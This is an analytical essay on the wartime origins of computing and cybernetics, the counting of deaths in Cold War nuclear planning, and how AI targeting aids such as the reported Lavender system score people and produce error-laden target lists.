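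The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of a way round this in 1946, while playing solitaire as he recovered from brain surgery. He wanted to know his chance of winning a game. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, far too many to work through, but he could estimate the chance by playing a hundred games and counting his wins. *Hitting the Jackpot*, a history published by Los Alamos, recounts how Ulam saw that a fast computer could apply the same approach to neutrons (Summerscales, 2023). Metropolis named the technique the Monte Carlo method, after the casino town where Ulam's uncle liked to gamble.

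In March 1947 von Neumann sent Los Alamos a detailed plan that represented the bomb as a set of spherical layers, including a core of fissile material and a surrounding "tamper" that bounces neutrons back. Because a sphere is the same in every direction, the computer had to track only four facts about a neutron: its distance from the centre, its angle of travel, its speed and the time. It then used random numbers to determine what happened to the neutron next. The following example uses invented but plausible figures for a neutron that starts at the centre of a core 8 cm in radius.

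1. **How far does it travel?** Neutrons in this material go an average distance λ before hitting a nucleus, and the chance of going further than d is e^(−d/λ). The computer picks a random number x between 0 and 1, sets this chance equal to x, and solves for the distance, d = −λ ln x. If λ is 3 cm and x is 0.40, d is about 2.7 cm, so the collision happens inside the core. If d had been more than 8 cm, the neutron would have entered the tamper, which has its own probabilities.
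2. **What kind of collision is it?** Suppose that the nucleus absorbs the neutron 2% of the time, scatters it 80% of the time and splits in the remaining 18%. The computer counts a random number below 0.02 as absorption, one between 0.02 and 0.82 as scattering, and anything higher as fission. It draws 0.55, so the neutron scatters.
3. **Where does it go next?** More random numbers give the neutron a new direction and speed. A draw of 0.70 then gives a flight of about 1.1 cm (assuming that λ has not changed), which keeps it inside the core whichever way it is heading.
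4. **What happens at the second collision?** The draw is 0.91, which means fission. A further random number sets how many neutrons come out, up to a maximum of four. If there are three, the first neutron's history is over and the computer follows each of the three in the same way.

For the real calculations, ENIAC looked up the probabilities in a table of 160 entries, which covered different materials, kinds of collision and ranges of speed. It also generated random numbers by squaring a long number and keeping the middle digits. With four digits, 1234 squared is 01522756, which gives 5227 as the next number. The starting number determines the whole sequence, but the sequence is irregular enough to use in place of truly random numbers.

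The history of one neutron reveals very little about a bomb. Haigh and colleagues describe how the operators began with 100 punched cards, one for each neutron, and stopped the simulated clock at fixed "census times". If the neutrons had multiplied since the last census, the chain reaction was growing, and the rate of growth indicated how good the design was. The operators then copied or discarded cards to return to 100 before running the next interval. A sample of this size gives only a rough answer. If each of 100 neutrons has an 18% chance of causing fission, the number that do will typically differ from 18 by about four, and halving the relative error takes four times as many neutrons.

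Klara von Neumann, John's wife, did much of the programming, although her formal training in mathematics had ended at school. She and Metropolis ran the first seven problems at Aberdeen in April and May 1948, producing more than 20,000 cards. These runs were mainly to check the technique, and work on actual weapon designs followed that autumn. Summerscales links the first calculations to the hydrogen bomb, but Haigh and colleagues find that the calculations simulated fission. Their account is more reliable because they reconstructed the programs from surviving diagrams and code.

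The work also changed computing. To run it, the team converted ENIAC from a machine programmed with cables and switches into one that followed coded instructions, with loops and branches. Haigh and colleagues consider the 1948 program the first in this modern style to run on any computer. The weapons calculations were secret, but Ulam promoted the Monte Carlo method on a lecture tour, and people now use it in finance, transport, medicine and AI. Today's language models usually use a similar step to produce text, assigning a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word) and drawing one at random.

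### Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

Cybernetics, the science of control and communication that treats animals, people and machines as feedback systems, grew out of a different wartime problem. Anti-aircraft guns were missing most of the German aircraft that were bombing Britain. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, on 20 September 1940, during the bombing.

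A shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach its target. In that time an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres, so a gunner has to aim at a place where the aircraft has not yet arrived. If the pilot flies straight, this is easy to work out, but a pilot under fire swerves. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a machine that would predict the swerving from the path so far. In a simplified form, their method estimates the position p at a time τ seconds ahead as a weighted sum of recent positions:

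p(t + τ) ≈ w₀p(t) + w₁p(t − 1) + w₂p(t − 2) + …

The weights w are chosen to minimize the average squared error. Assuming straight flight fixes the first two weights at 1 + τ and −τ and the rest at zero. Wiener's approach let the weights depend on the statistics of the flight, so the prediction would reflect, for example, a regular sway from left to right.

Najafi and Galison (2003), in an interview also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, explain that the machine was unusual in starting each time with no data and learning from the last few tens of seconds of one aircraft's flight. What it learned about one pilot was of little use for predicting another. It also did not try to separate the pilot from the aircraft. A sway might come from the pilot's habits, a fault in the design or a gust of wind, and the cause made no difference to the gunner. Wiener treated pilot and aircraft together as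 a servomechanism, a device that corrects itself by feedback, as a thermostat does when it compares a room's temperature with the setting and turns the heating on or off.

The predictor never went into service. It could predict only a few seconds ahead, and even ten seconds would have been too few. Bell Laboratories' M-9 gun director, which did reach the battlefield, used the simpler assumption that targets flew straight. German flying bombs did fly straight, and the M-9 was very effective against them. But the officials who saw Wiener's predictor found its short predictions uncanny, because it seemed to anticipate what a person intended to do.

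In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a paper that extended the idea to all purposeful behaviour. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the central idea as a system acting to reduce the gap between its present state and the intended one. This could describe a torpedo following a ship or a person reaching for a glass. Wiener came to think that intention was just this kind of self-correction. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the paper's definition of purpose ruled out almost nothing. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite final state, but nobody would say it meant to. Wiener replied that even a weighted roulette wheel could count as purposeful, though only passively, unlike a guided missile. His reply keeps the definition consistent but leaves out most of what people mean by "purpose".

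### From the enemy to everyone

Galison argues that Wiener's picture of the enemy became a picture of human beings in general. He distinguishes it from two other wartime images, the enemy as a racial inferior and the enemy as an anonymous figure far below a bomber. Wiener's enemy was intelligent but closed to inspection, so Wiener could only model his behaviour from outside. The Allied gunner also had delays and habits that affected where the shell went, and Wiener analysed him in the same way. He then extended the model to people who had nothing to do with the war. In 1944 the psychologist Edwin Boring gave him a list of 14 mental abilities to reproduce with circuits.

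Galison sees a similar pattern in city planning. American analysts who had studied the bombing of German industry walked through the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and began to ask what would happen to Pittsburgh in a similar attack. Planners then mapped their own cities as targets and looked for ways to spread out homes and factories.

The evidence for the first part of the thesis is good, because we can follow Wiener's thinking from the pilot to the gunner to the general theory. It is harder to say how much of the general theory came from the war. Pickering points out that engineers had used feedback since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines, and he traces the blurring of animals and machines in the 1943 paper to Rosenblueth, a physiologist. Galison claims only that the war gave thousands of engineers experience with feedback devices and made them receptive to Wiener's ideas,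 not that history could have gone no other way. He thinks people who adopt cybernetics today take on some of its military associations, but he rejects the view that an idea brings its whole original setting wherever it goes.

In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of *The Closed World*, the historian Paul Edwards (1996) argues that the postwar history of computers cannot be separated from American strategy in the Cold War. By a "closed world" he means a place where everything that happens becomes part of one central conflict. Computers helped to create such a world by making it possible to control forces across the globe from one centre. They also served as a metaphor that encouraged officials to think of world politics as a system that experts could manage. Edwards links early AI and cognitive psychology to the same military projects because both treated the mind as a processor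 of information, and people who can be described that way are easier to fit into a large technical system.

His first example is Operation Igloo White, which the US Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 at a cost of about a billion dollars a year. Aircraft scattered sensors along the supply routes through Laos, and computers in Thailand turned the signals into moving white lines on a map. The computers then guided jets to the right map square and could release the bombs. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A 1971 Senate report noted that the previous year's claims alone far exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with recorded engine noise and bags of urine.

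Igloo White is strong evidence that a computer system can mislead its operators when they judge it by its own output. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the system did little that we would now call intelligent and the Air Force had its own reasons to exaggerate. Edwards bases the link between AI and the Cold War on the people and projects they shared. These are evidence that the military influenced the field, but not of how different AI would have been without that influence.

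### The argument from origin

Neither historian claims that today's AI is military by nature. Someone who wanted to defend that conclusion could use their work to argue as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons and the electronic computer both arose in the Second World War, partly through the same people.
2. The circumstances in which a technology arises shape its purposes and the habits of thought of those who use it.
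3. AI descends from the wartime computer and from cybernetics.
4. Therefore AI carries a military logic, meaning that it inclines people to see the world as a set of opponents and targets to predict and control.

Judging something by its origin rather than by what it is now is the genetic fallacy. The second premise is supposed to prevent this by supplying a cause that connects the origin with the present. Sometimes there is such a cause. A warhead built in 1960 can still destroy a city because its designers made it for that purpose and nobody has changed it. But the premise is false as a general rule, as the Monte Carlo method shows. Hospital physicists use it to calculate how much radiation a tumour will receive, following particles through a patient's body much as Klara von Neumann's program followed neutrons through a bomb. The mathematics is similar, but the purpose is to save the patient.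 So anyone who thinks AI has kept its military character has to show what preserved it.

The first premise is true in outline but needs correcting. ENIAC was built for the Second World War but started work too late to be used in it. British codebreakers did use an electronic computer, Colossus, against German ciphers during the war, but the British government kept it secret for decades afterwards, which limited its influence. ENIAC's late start makes it harder to present the computer as a product of wartime emergency, but it doesn't show that the computer's origins were peaceful. ENIAC's first job was a calculation for a much larger bomb, at a time when the United States was not at war. Von Neumann also led expeditions to Aberdeen to try out weather forecasting on the same machine. ENIAC could do all of this because it was general-purpose, and the problems it worked on depended on who had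 access to it.

The third premise leaves out many of AI's origins. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936 to settle a question in pure mathematics. Edwards notes that George Stibitz, Howard Aiken and John Atanasoff were all building automatic calculators in the United States before the war, though few people paid attention to these machines until the military needed them. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, gave money for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. Much of the AI that followed manipulated symbols according to rules, an approach Pickering describes as quite different from the cybernetic model of the brain.

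The US Navy also paid for the perceptron, a machine of the late 1950s that is an ancestor of today's neural networks. A language model also resembles Wiener's predictor. Both learn to predict the next part of a sequence from the earlier parts by adjusting numbers to reduce error, and neither needs access to the mind that produced the sequence. But minimising squared errors is a much older technique than anti-aircraft guns. Legendre and Gauss published it in the early nineteenth century and used it to calculate the orbits of comets and planets, so any outlook it kept from its first users would come from astronomy rather than the military.

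Today's AI models also have a more immediate origin in commerce. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most of these models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. The chips that made it practical to train large models descended from chips for video games. OpenAI prohibited military uses of its models until January 2024, more than a year after it released ChatGPT. If a technology's origins shape its purpose, these commercial origins should matter at least as much as the events of the 1940s, and they would lead us to expect a technology designed to attract customers.

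### Funding after the war

A defender of the argument can concede all this about AI's beginnings and still argue that AI has a military character because military institutions afterwards kept funding computing, training its engineers and supplying the problems they worked on. The defender then avoids the genetic fallacy by explaining how the original influence lasted.

Lazarus and colleagues describe a policy by the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then ran the American nuclear weapons programme, to encourage companies to manufacture computers. IBM delivered the first of its 701 machines to Los Alamos in 1953. Von Neumann, by then a consultant to both, arranged the delivery. The laboratory later helped IBM design a faster computer, and from 1952 to about 1970 it doubled its computing capacity every two years. The weapons laboratories were such important customers that they influenced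 how manufacturers designed supercomputers. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the work at leading American AI laboratories, including those at MIT and Stanford.

The continuity of ideas is less certain. Najafi and Galison's interview connects Wiener's enemy with the data mining that followed the attacks of September 2001, when governments began searching travel and financial records for the patterns of unknown terrorists. Galison worries that such searches turn ordinary citizens into targets as well. Banks look for fraud in much the same way, however, and would have had reason to do so without Wiener, so the resemblance, though striking, does not show that the idea came from the war. Showing that would require tracing who learned it from whom.

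In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In June the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million, for uses that included "warfighting", and in July it gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. These agreements show that the American military now wants frontier models and that the leading companies are willing to supply them. But military money plays a much smaller part than it did in the 1940s. The Army paid for all of ENIAC. OpenAI's revenue was already running at about $10 billion a year when it signed the Pentagon contract, which was worth at most about 2% of that. The military was also buying a product that companies had developed mainly for other customers.

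In a dispute in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for anything the law allowed, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI then announced its own agreement to provide models for classified networks. This fight between supplier and customer over what the system was for would be hard to explain if a military logic had been built into AI since the 1940s.

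The dispute does support the more limited claim that a government can push AI towards military purposes by choosing its suppliers and penalising those that refuse. This pressure would work just as well on a technology with an entirely peaceful past. It also depends on present budgets, laws and contract terms, which, unlike ENIAC's work in December 1945, people can change.

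## How nuclear strategy counted human lives

American officials in the 1950s and 1960s planned for nuclear war largely in numbers. They had new computers and, in Robert McNamara's Pentagon, a budgeting system that *We Defend Every Place* links to "ream after ream" of cost-benefit calculations. Critics have complained ever since that this planning lost sight of people, which they usually call the abstraction of human life. The phrase covers several practices, and not all of them are faults.

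Decision-makers abstract human life when they represent people only as numbers, categories or data points. A president who reads a casualty estimate and also thinks about who the casualties would be has not abstracted anyone in this sense. Abstraction is complete when nothing about the people except their number or category could change the decision.

Counting deaths means estimating how many people will die. Treating deaths as interchangeable means basing a decision on the total regardless of who dies, or letting something else, such as new births or economic growth, make up for the deaths. Hiding deaths means describing the killing in words that leave out the people killed. Each can occur without the others. For example, a war memorial counts the dead but also names each of them. People who say "collateral damage" hide civilian deaths without counting them.

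### The first integrated war plan

In 1960 the Eisenhower administration approved SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, which combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army for the first time. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes two versions of the attack. If the United States struck first, on warning of a Soviet attack, it would send more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If it retaliated with only the forces on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets.

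The planners needed so many weapons because they required a very high chance of destroying each target. If each weapon succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 75%, two weapons give a 94% chance and three give 98%, so meeting a 95% requirement takes three. SIOP-62 required 95% for targets that directly threatened the United States, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). By the plan's standards, destroying a city like Nagasaki took three 80-kiloton bombs, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki itself. The formula does not include deaths, which followed from the choice of targets and which officials could total afterwards.

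In June 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that a full attack would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Unredacted gives the Soviet share as 54%, but 108 million is almost exactly half of 217 million. Burr (2023), writing later about the same report, puts the share at about 50%.

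Other totals for the same plan are much higher. The historian Fred Kaplan, who took notes on Navy files before the Navy closed them again, found an estimate of 285 million Soviet and Chinese deaths. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled that the Joint Chiefs gave the White House a document in 1961 estimating about 600 million deaths. Nobody has yet found that document, so the figure rests on his testimony. It is larger partly because it also covers Eastern Europe and the allied and neutral countries where fallout would land. The count therefore depends on whose deaths the planners include, when they stop counting and which effects they leave out. Most official estimates covered mainly blast and ignored the fires that would burn whole cities, so they were probably too low.

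SIOP-62 also treated deaths as interchangeable, which seems worse than counting them. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan did not distinguish between communist countries at war with the United States and those that were not. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended a briefing on the plan, remembered someone asking whether the Air Force could leave China out if China was not involved. A hundred million lives depended on the answer, but the planners had not thought the question worth asking. General Thomas Power, who ran the bomber force, replied that it could, but he hoped nobody would think of it because it would ruin the plan.

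Counting deaths seems to have alarmed at least some of the people who saw the results. Eisenhower said his first report on the SIOP-62 war plan frightened the devil out of him. In July 1961 Kennedy heard a separate briefing on a Soviet surprise attack and the American response. It projected that 48 to 71 million Americans would be killed outright, and that after a month 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, recalled Kennedy saying afterwards, "And we call ourselves the human race." But this alarm did not quickly produce a better plan. The next version added options, which one insider described as five choices for massive retaliation.

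### Assured destruction as a number

The number of deaths expected under SIOP-62 was a result of the plan, but McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, made the number of deaths a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy. Under an early memorandum published by the National Security Archive, assured destruction required the ability to destroy both the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies", which left open how much destruction was enough. McNamara's department settled on the ability to kill 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy 50% of Soviet industry.

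The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the criterion summarises calculations published by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two of the officials who worked on it. Delivering 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of Soviet industry. Delivering 200 would raise those shares to 21% and 72%. Enthoven and Smith's own table continues to 400 warheads, which would kill 30% of the population but destroy only 76% of industry. Soviet industry was concentrated in relatively few cities, so little of it would be left to target after the first few hundred warheads.

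These diminishing returns gave McNamara a reason to stop buying missiles. One analysis of the force planned for 1969, published in the State Department's records, concludes that 1,200 Minuteman missiles would be adequate and that more would add little usable military power. The Air Force had wanted many more. A grim calculation about deaths limited the arsenal, probably more effectively than any other argument would have in a budget meeting.

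The criterion was much weaker as a claim about deterrence. Enthoven and Smith call the chosen level a judgment by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. They had no way to show that Soviet leaders would fear losing 20% of their people but would risk losing 10%. The Soviet Union's experience in the Second World War, when it lost about 27 million people, roughly one in seven, and kept fighting, is little help in setting the number, because a country under invasion will bear losses that its leaders would never choose to risk.

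McNamara treated American deaths as a cost, as most cost-benefit analysis would. In 1962 he told Kennedy that a first strike would still leave the Soviets enough missiles to kill about 50 million Americans, which was not an "acceptable" level of damage. Soviet deaths, however, counted towards the number that American forces had to be able to inflict. A warhead that killed more people was better by that measure, and the death of a factory worker's child counted as much as that of a Politburo member. The criterion was used to decide what weapons to buy, and the actual war plan continued to aim at many military targets. Still, the criterion set a required number of deaths among people who would have had no say in starting the war.

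### Kahn's table

Herman Kahn thought that people were refusing to count. He was a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, argued that a thermonuclear war would be an unprecedented catastrophe but still a "limited" one, and that its limits might depend sharply on preparations made beforehand. His book *On Thermonuclear War* followed in 1960. It contains a table called "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", which pairs the number of Americans killed with the time the economy would need to recover:

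| Dead | Economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

Kahn argued that these rows describe different outcomes. People who call every nuclear war the end of the world have no reason to prefer one that kills 20 million people to one that kills 40 million, even though 20 million fewer people would die.

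Suppose a government uses such a comparison to decide whether to build fallout shelters. If war comes, the shelters would reduce American deaths from 40 million to 20 million and the recovery from 20 years to 10. Suppose also that the chance of war over the next decade is 5%, a figure invented for this example because Kahn's table gives no probabilities. Expected American deaths are then 2 million without shelters and 1 million with them. The government would weigh the 1 million fewer expected deaths and the faster recovery against the price of the shelters.

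The answer depends on two things that the table leaves out. The first is whether shelters affect the chance of war. A government that expects to survive might take more risks, or its rival might think it was preparing to attack. If shelters raised the chance of war from 5% to 10%, expected American deaths would return to 2 million, the same as without shelters.

The other omission is everyone who is not American. Suppose that a war would also kill 100 million Soviet citizens, and that shelters would raise its probability only from 5% to 6%:

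| | Expected American deaths | Expected Soviet deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shelters | 2.0 million | 5.0 million | 7.0 million |
| With shelters | 1.2 million | 6.0 million | 7.2 million |

The shelters now save 800,000 Americans in expectation and cause a million Soviet deaths. A government should build them if it counts only its own citizens but not if it counts everybody, and the arithmetic is equally rigorous in both cases.

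Besides deaths, *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) lists genetic damage, postwar medical problems and long-term recovery among the risks that leaders would weigh. Kahn also asked many Americans how many American deaths they would accept in a war to punish a Soviet attack on Europe. He reported that after about 15 minutes of discussion, their answers usually fell between 10 and 60 million.

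The recovery column is more doubtful than the deaths column. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so in the last row nearly nine in ten are dead. If the economy returned to its old level a century later, almost nobody who had lived before the war would be alive to benefit. Calling this "recovery" treats the later population as a replacement for the earlier one. Kahn could be flippant about replacement. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* quotes his imagined answer to a president who fears losing most American cities: "That's not entirely fatal, we've built some spares."

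In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used similar language more cautiously in *The Effects of Nuclear War*. For a Soviet attack limited to American missile silos and bases, the report says the economy would eventually recover, although the people killed would take some decades to be "replaced" in a demographic or economic sense. The quotation marks around "replaced" suggest that the Office knew what was wrong with the word. For larger attacks, the report says it seemed "beyond calculation" whether a real recovery was possible at all. Kahn's precise-looking intervals of 10, 20 and 50 years are therefore better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

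### Newman's attack and Kahn's defence

The science writer James Newman reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in Scientific American in 1961. He asked whether Kahn really existed, since nobody could write or think like this, and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder: how to plan it, how to commit it". A recent essay at Common Dreams applies his question to the heads of AI companies, calling them "the Herman Kahns of our time". They resemble Kahn in how calmly they discuss enormous numbers of deaths. But Kahn was advising a government about weapons it already had, while the companies are building the systems whose risks they describe.

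Kahn replied that calm analysis is what such a subject needs. To people who disliked the icy rationality of his work, he liked to answer by asking if they would prefer a warm, human error. His more serious argument is that refusing to compare outcomes can make the worst ones more likely. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If leaders believe that any nuclear war means annihilation, they will not start one in response to anything less than an attack on their own country.
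2. A rival who knows this can push them out of places such as Berlin a little at a time.
3. Each side then answers the other's threats with larger ones, and neither has prepared a way to limit the fighting.
4. A country that has studied how to fight and survive can make more credible threats, so the rival is less likely to begin.

In a 1960 article, Kahn said he sympathised with people who felt uneasy about preparing to fight a nuclear war, but called their attitude "close to irresponsible".

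The argument is strongest where it concerns knowledge. If shelters or a delay in launching could save 20 million people, someone has to calculate that, and being disgusted by the calculation would not save them. Kahn was also right that vague horror can itself be abstract. He complained about a 1955 statement by 52 Nobel laureates which warned that nations unwilling to renounce force would "cease to exist". The statement treated all nations as interchangeable, without distinguishing attackers from neutrals, and did not say how much damage a war would do.

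Steps 3 and 4 need much more evidence. Kahn wanted the United States to be able to start a nuclear war as well as survive one, because he thought its threats to defend Europe would not be credible otherwise. Soviet leaders might have seen the same preparations as a reason to strike first. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger. When Newman charged that Kahn's book justified mass murder, he ignored how much of it is about preventing war. But Kahn's defence of studying war does not by itself justify having the ability to start one, and critics could accept his table while rejecting that policy.

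### The language of defence intellectuals

Many official papers openly counted the dead in millions, but their wording could make the numbers seem smaller. *Consequences TN War 1961* ("TN" stands for thermonuclear) estimates that Soviet weapons surviving an American strike might cause nine million "mortalities" in the United States. It expects "inefficiency in targeting", such as aiming some weapons at smaller cities, to halve that number, sparing more than four million people. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) ask whether deterrence requires only "small damage", which they illustrate with 10 million Russian dead.

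Carol Cohn studied this language in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). She uses "defence intellectuals" to mean the academics and consultants who move between universities, think tanks and government and supply the theories behind nuclear policy. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy. She then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with the staff and learned to speak as they did.

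She expected cold people but found many of them likeable. Their vocabulary included "countervalue" attacks (attacks on cities) and "clean" bombs, which release more of their energy as blast and less as radioactive fallout. She also heard a lot of sexual and domestic imagery. When she asked questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she learned the acronyms. Using them was fun and made her feel in control, because the speaker takes the position of someone using the weapons rather than someone underneath them. But as she became more fluent, she found it harder to say what she believed. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to the balance between arsenals.

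Her most revealing example is an argument about a first strike. Each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. A strategist could conclude that the aggressor ends up worse off, even though a thousand nuclear weapons have exploded in the victim's country and none in the aggressor's. The conclusion makes sense only if "worse off" means having fewer missiles. The arithmetic is correct, and it leaves people out without using any euphemism, because the question was only about weapons.

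Cohn's account is good evidence of what people said at the centre and of how it felt to learn their language. The change in Cohn herself is especially valuable evidence. She arrived as a critic of nuclear weapons and still caught herself taking part in whole discussions without thinking about human beings, so the effect did not depend on prior indifference. But she was one observer at one centre, with no comparison group, and her account cannot show how common the effect was or whether it changed any policy. People who already think mainly about weapons may also prefer language suited to that subject. Shoup and Ellsberg knew the official vocabulary thoroughly and still objected, so it evidently does not prevent moral thought. Kahn agreed with Cohn that language shapes belief. He warned in 1960 that "belief follows language as much as the other way round", although he was worried about phrases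 like "mutual annihilation".

### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

Even if planners counted everyone, used plain words and thought carefully about the people in the target cities, they would still face a problem that the philosopher Gregory Kavka described in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978).

Kavka considers a situation in which a country can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate. The retaliation would kill many innocent people and, if the attack came anyway, would do no good that could justify it. For example, suppose that without a threat there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills 50 million people, or 5 million expected deaths. A sincere threat to kill 80 million in return reduces the chance to 1%. The attack and retaliation together would kill 130 million, so expected deaths fall to 1.3 million. Judged by its consequences, forming the intention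 is clearly right. But if the attack comes, carrying out the threat would kill 80 million more people without saving anyone.

So it may be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. This conflicts with a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka answers that the principle suits ordinary intentions, whose main effect is to bring about the act. A deterrent intention also influences the adversary, and a person forms it in order never to act on it. A defender of the principle can reply that the intention is still a real readiness to kill innocent people, whatever its purpose.

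An undetected bluff would reduce expected deaths in the example to half a million, since nobody would retaliate, but Kavka's case assumes that only a real intention to retaliate will deter an attack. That is a fair assumption for a large nuclear force, because thousands of people have to train for the launch, and someone might talk if their leaders had secretly decided against it. The argument also depends on the figures. If the threat lowered the chance of attack only from 10% to 5%, expected deaths would be 6.5 million, more than with no threat at all, and Kavka's argument would no longer apply.

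The paradox shows that the complaint about abstraction is incomplete, because a leader could picture every victim and still conclude that it was right to make the threat but would be wrong to carry it out. Kavka points out that a rational and morally good person may be unable to form the intention to retaliate, knowing there would be no reason to carry it out, and so might have to become a worse person to deter the attack. Describing 80 million people as a percentage of a population is one way to make that intention easier to hold, which may be one reason the abstraction persists.

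In 1981, Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, suggested placing the nuclear launch codes in a capsule beside the heart of a volunteer, who would accompany the president and carry a large knife. To get the codes and kill tens of millions of people, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher reported that the idea horrified his friends in the Pentagon. They said that having to kill someone might distort the president's judgment and that he might never push the button.

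## How AI systems represent people in decisions about killing

Nuclear planners in the 1960s knew roughly how many people lived in each target city, but almost nothing about any individual. An army today may hold phone records, photographs and location data on nearly everyone in a territory, and it can use software to pick out people who look like fighters. It may still kill a person without anyone considering this information, depending on how the software represents people and what officers do with its output.

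### From a person to a score

A targeting aid is software that helps an army choose whom or what to attack. It does not have to control a weapon. To find individuals, it extracts *features* from records about a whole population. Features are facts it can compare across people, such as how often someone changes phone number. The developers also supply the records of people the army already believes are fighters. The software adjusts the weight of each feature until most of these people score highly and most others do not. It can then score anyone.

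Take two imaginary men. One is a shopkeeper who lost his home and phone in the bombing and has moved between relatives ever since. His neighbourhood's messaging group happens to include a fighter. The other is a courier for an armed group, who moves often, carries messages by hand and owns no phone. With invented weights, they might score as follows:

| Feature | Points | Shopkeeper | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
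| Starting score | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| In a messaging group with a known fighter | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Changed phone number twice this year | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Moved house three times this year | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Regular calls with someone already listed | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 70 | 20 |

If the army sets a threshold of 65, the shopkeeper goes on a list for human review and the courier does not. The facts recorded about the shopkeeper are all correct, but he scores highly because people displaced by war behave, in these respects, like people hiding from an army. The score measures his resemblance to known fighters, so he could reach 70 without having done anything hostile. A score of 70 can be read as a 70% chance that he is a fighter only if someone has checked that about 70% of people with that score are fighters.

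Mistakes in the records of known fighters affect how the software scores everyone else. If the records wrongly list some ambulance drivers as fighters, the software will learn to give higher scores to people who live like ambulance drivers.

### A rare target and a small error rate

A system can classify nearly everyone correctly and still produce a list of suspected fighters in which most of the names are wrong. Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters, and the system lists 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. The list then contains 18,000 fighters and 49,000 other people, so 73% of the names are wrong, even though the system has classified about 95% of the adults correctly.

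In general, if a share b of the population are fighters, and the system lists a share s of the fighters and a share f of everyone else, then:

correct share of the list = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

When b is small, even a low f produces more wrong names than right ones, because non-fighters far outnumber fighters. If the territory had 2,000 fighters instead of 20,000 and the error rates stayed the same, more than 96% of the names would be wrong.

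A higher threshold makes the list more accurate. Suppose the system now lists only 50% of fighters and 0.1% of everyone else. The list then has 10,000 fighters and 980 other people, so about 9% of the people on it are not fighters. But the system misses the other 10,000 fighters, and an army that wants more targets can get them immediately by lowering the threshold again.

"90% accurate" could mean that the system classifies 90% of the population correctly or that 90% of the names on the list are right, and the difference between the two could be tens of thousands of people.

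### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described one such system, Lavender, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The two outlets had already reported on the Gospel, an Israeli system that proposed buildings to attack, whereas Lavender marked people, as Common Dreams explained.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune's (2024) summary of the account notes that the software was trained partly on the records of some civil defence workers. Its features included social media connections. One source said the number of names changed all the time because it depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

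The reported accuracy of 90% seems to refer to the list. The sources said officers checked a sample of several hundred names before the army approved the system for wide use. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that at least 10% of the people sampled had no apparent association with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. The rate is much lower than the 73% in the invented example, but officers were using this list to decide whom to kill.

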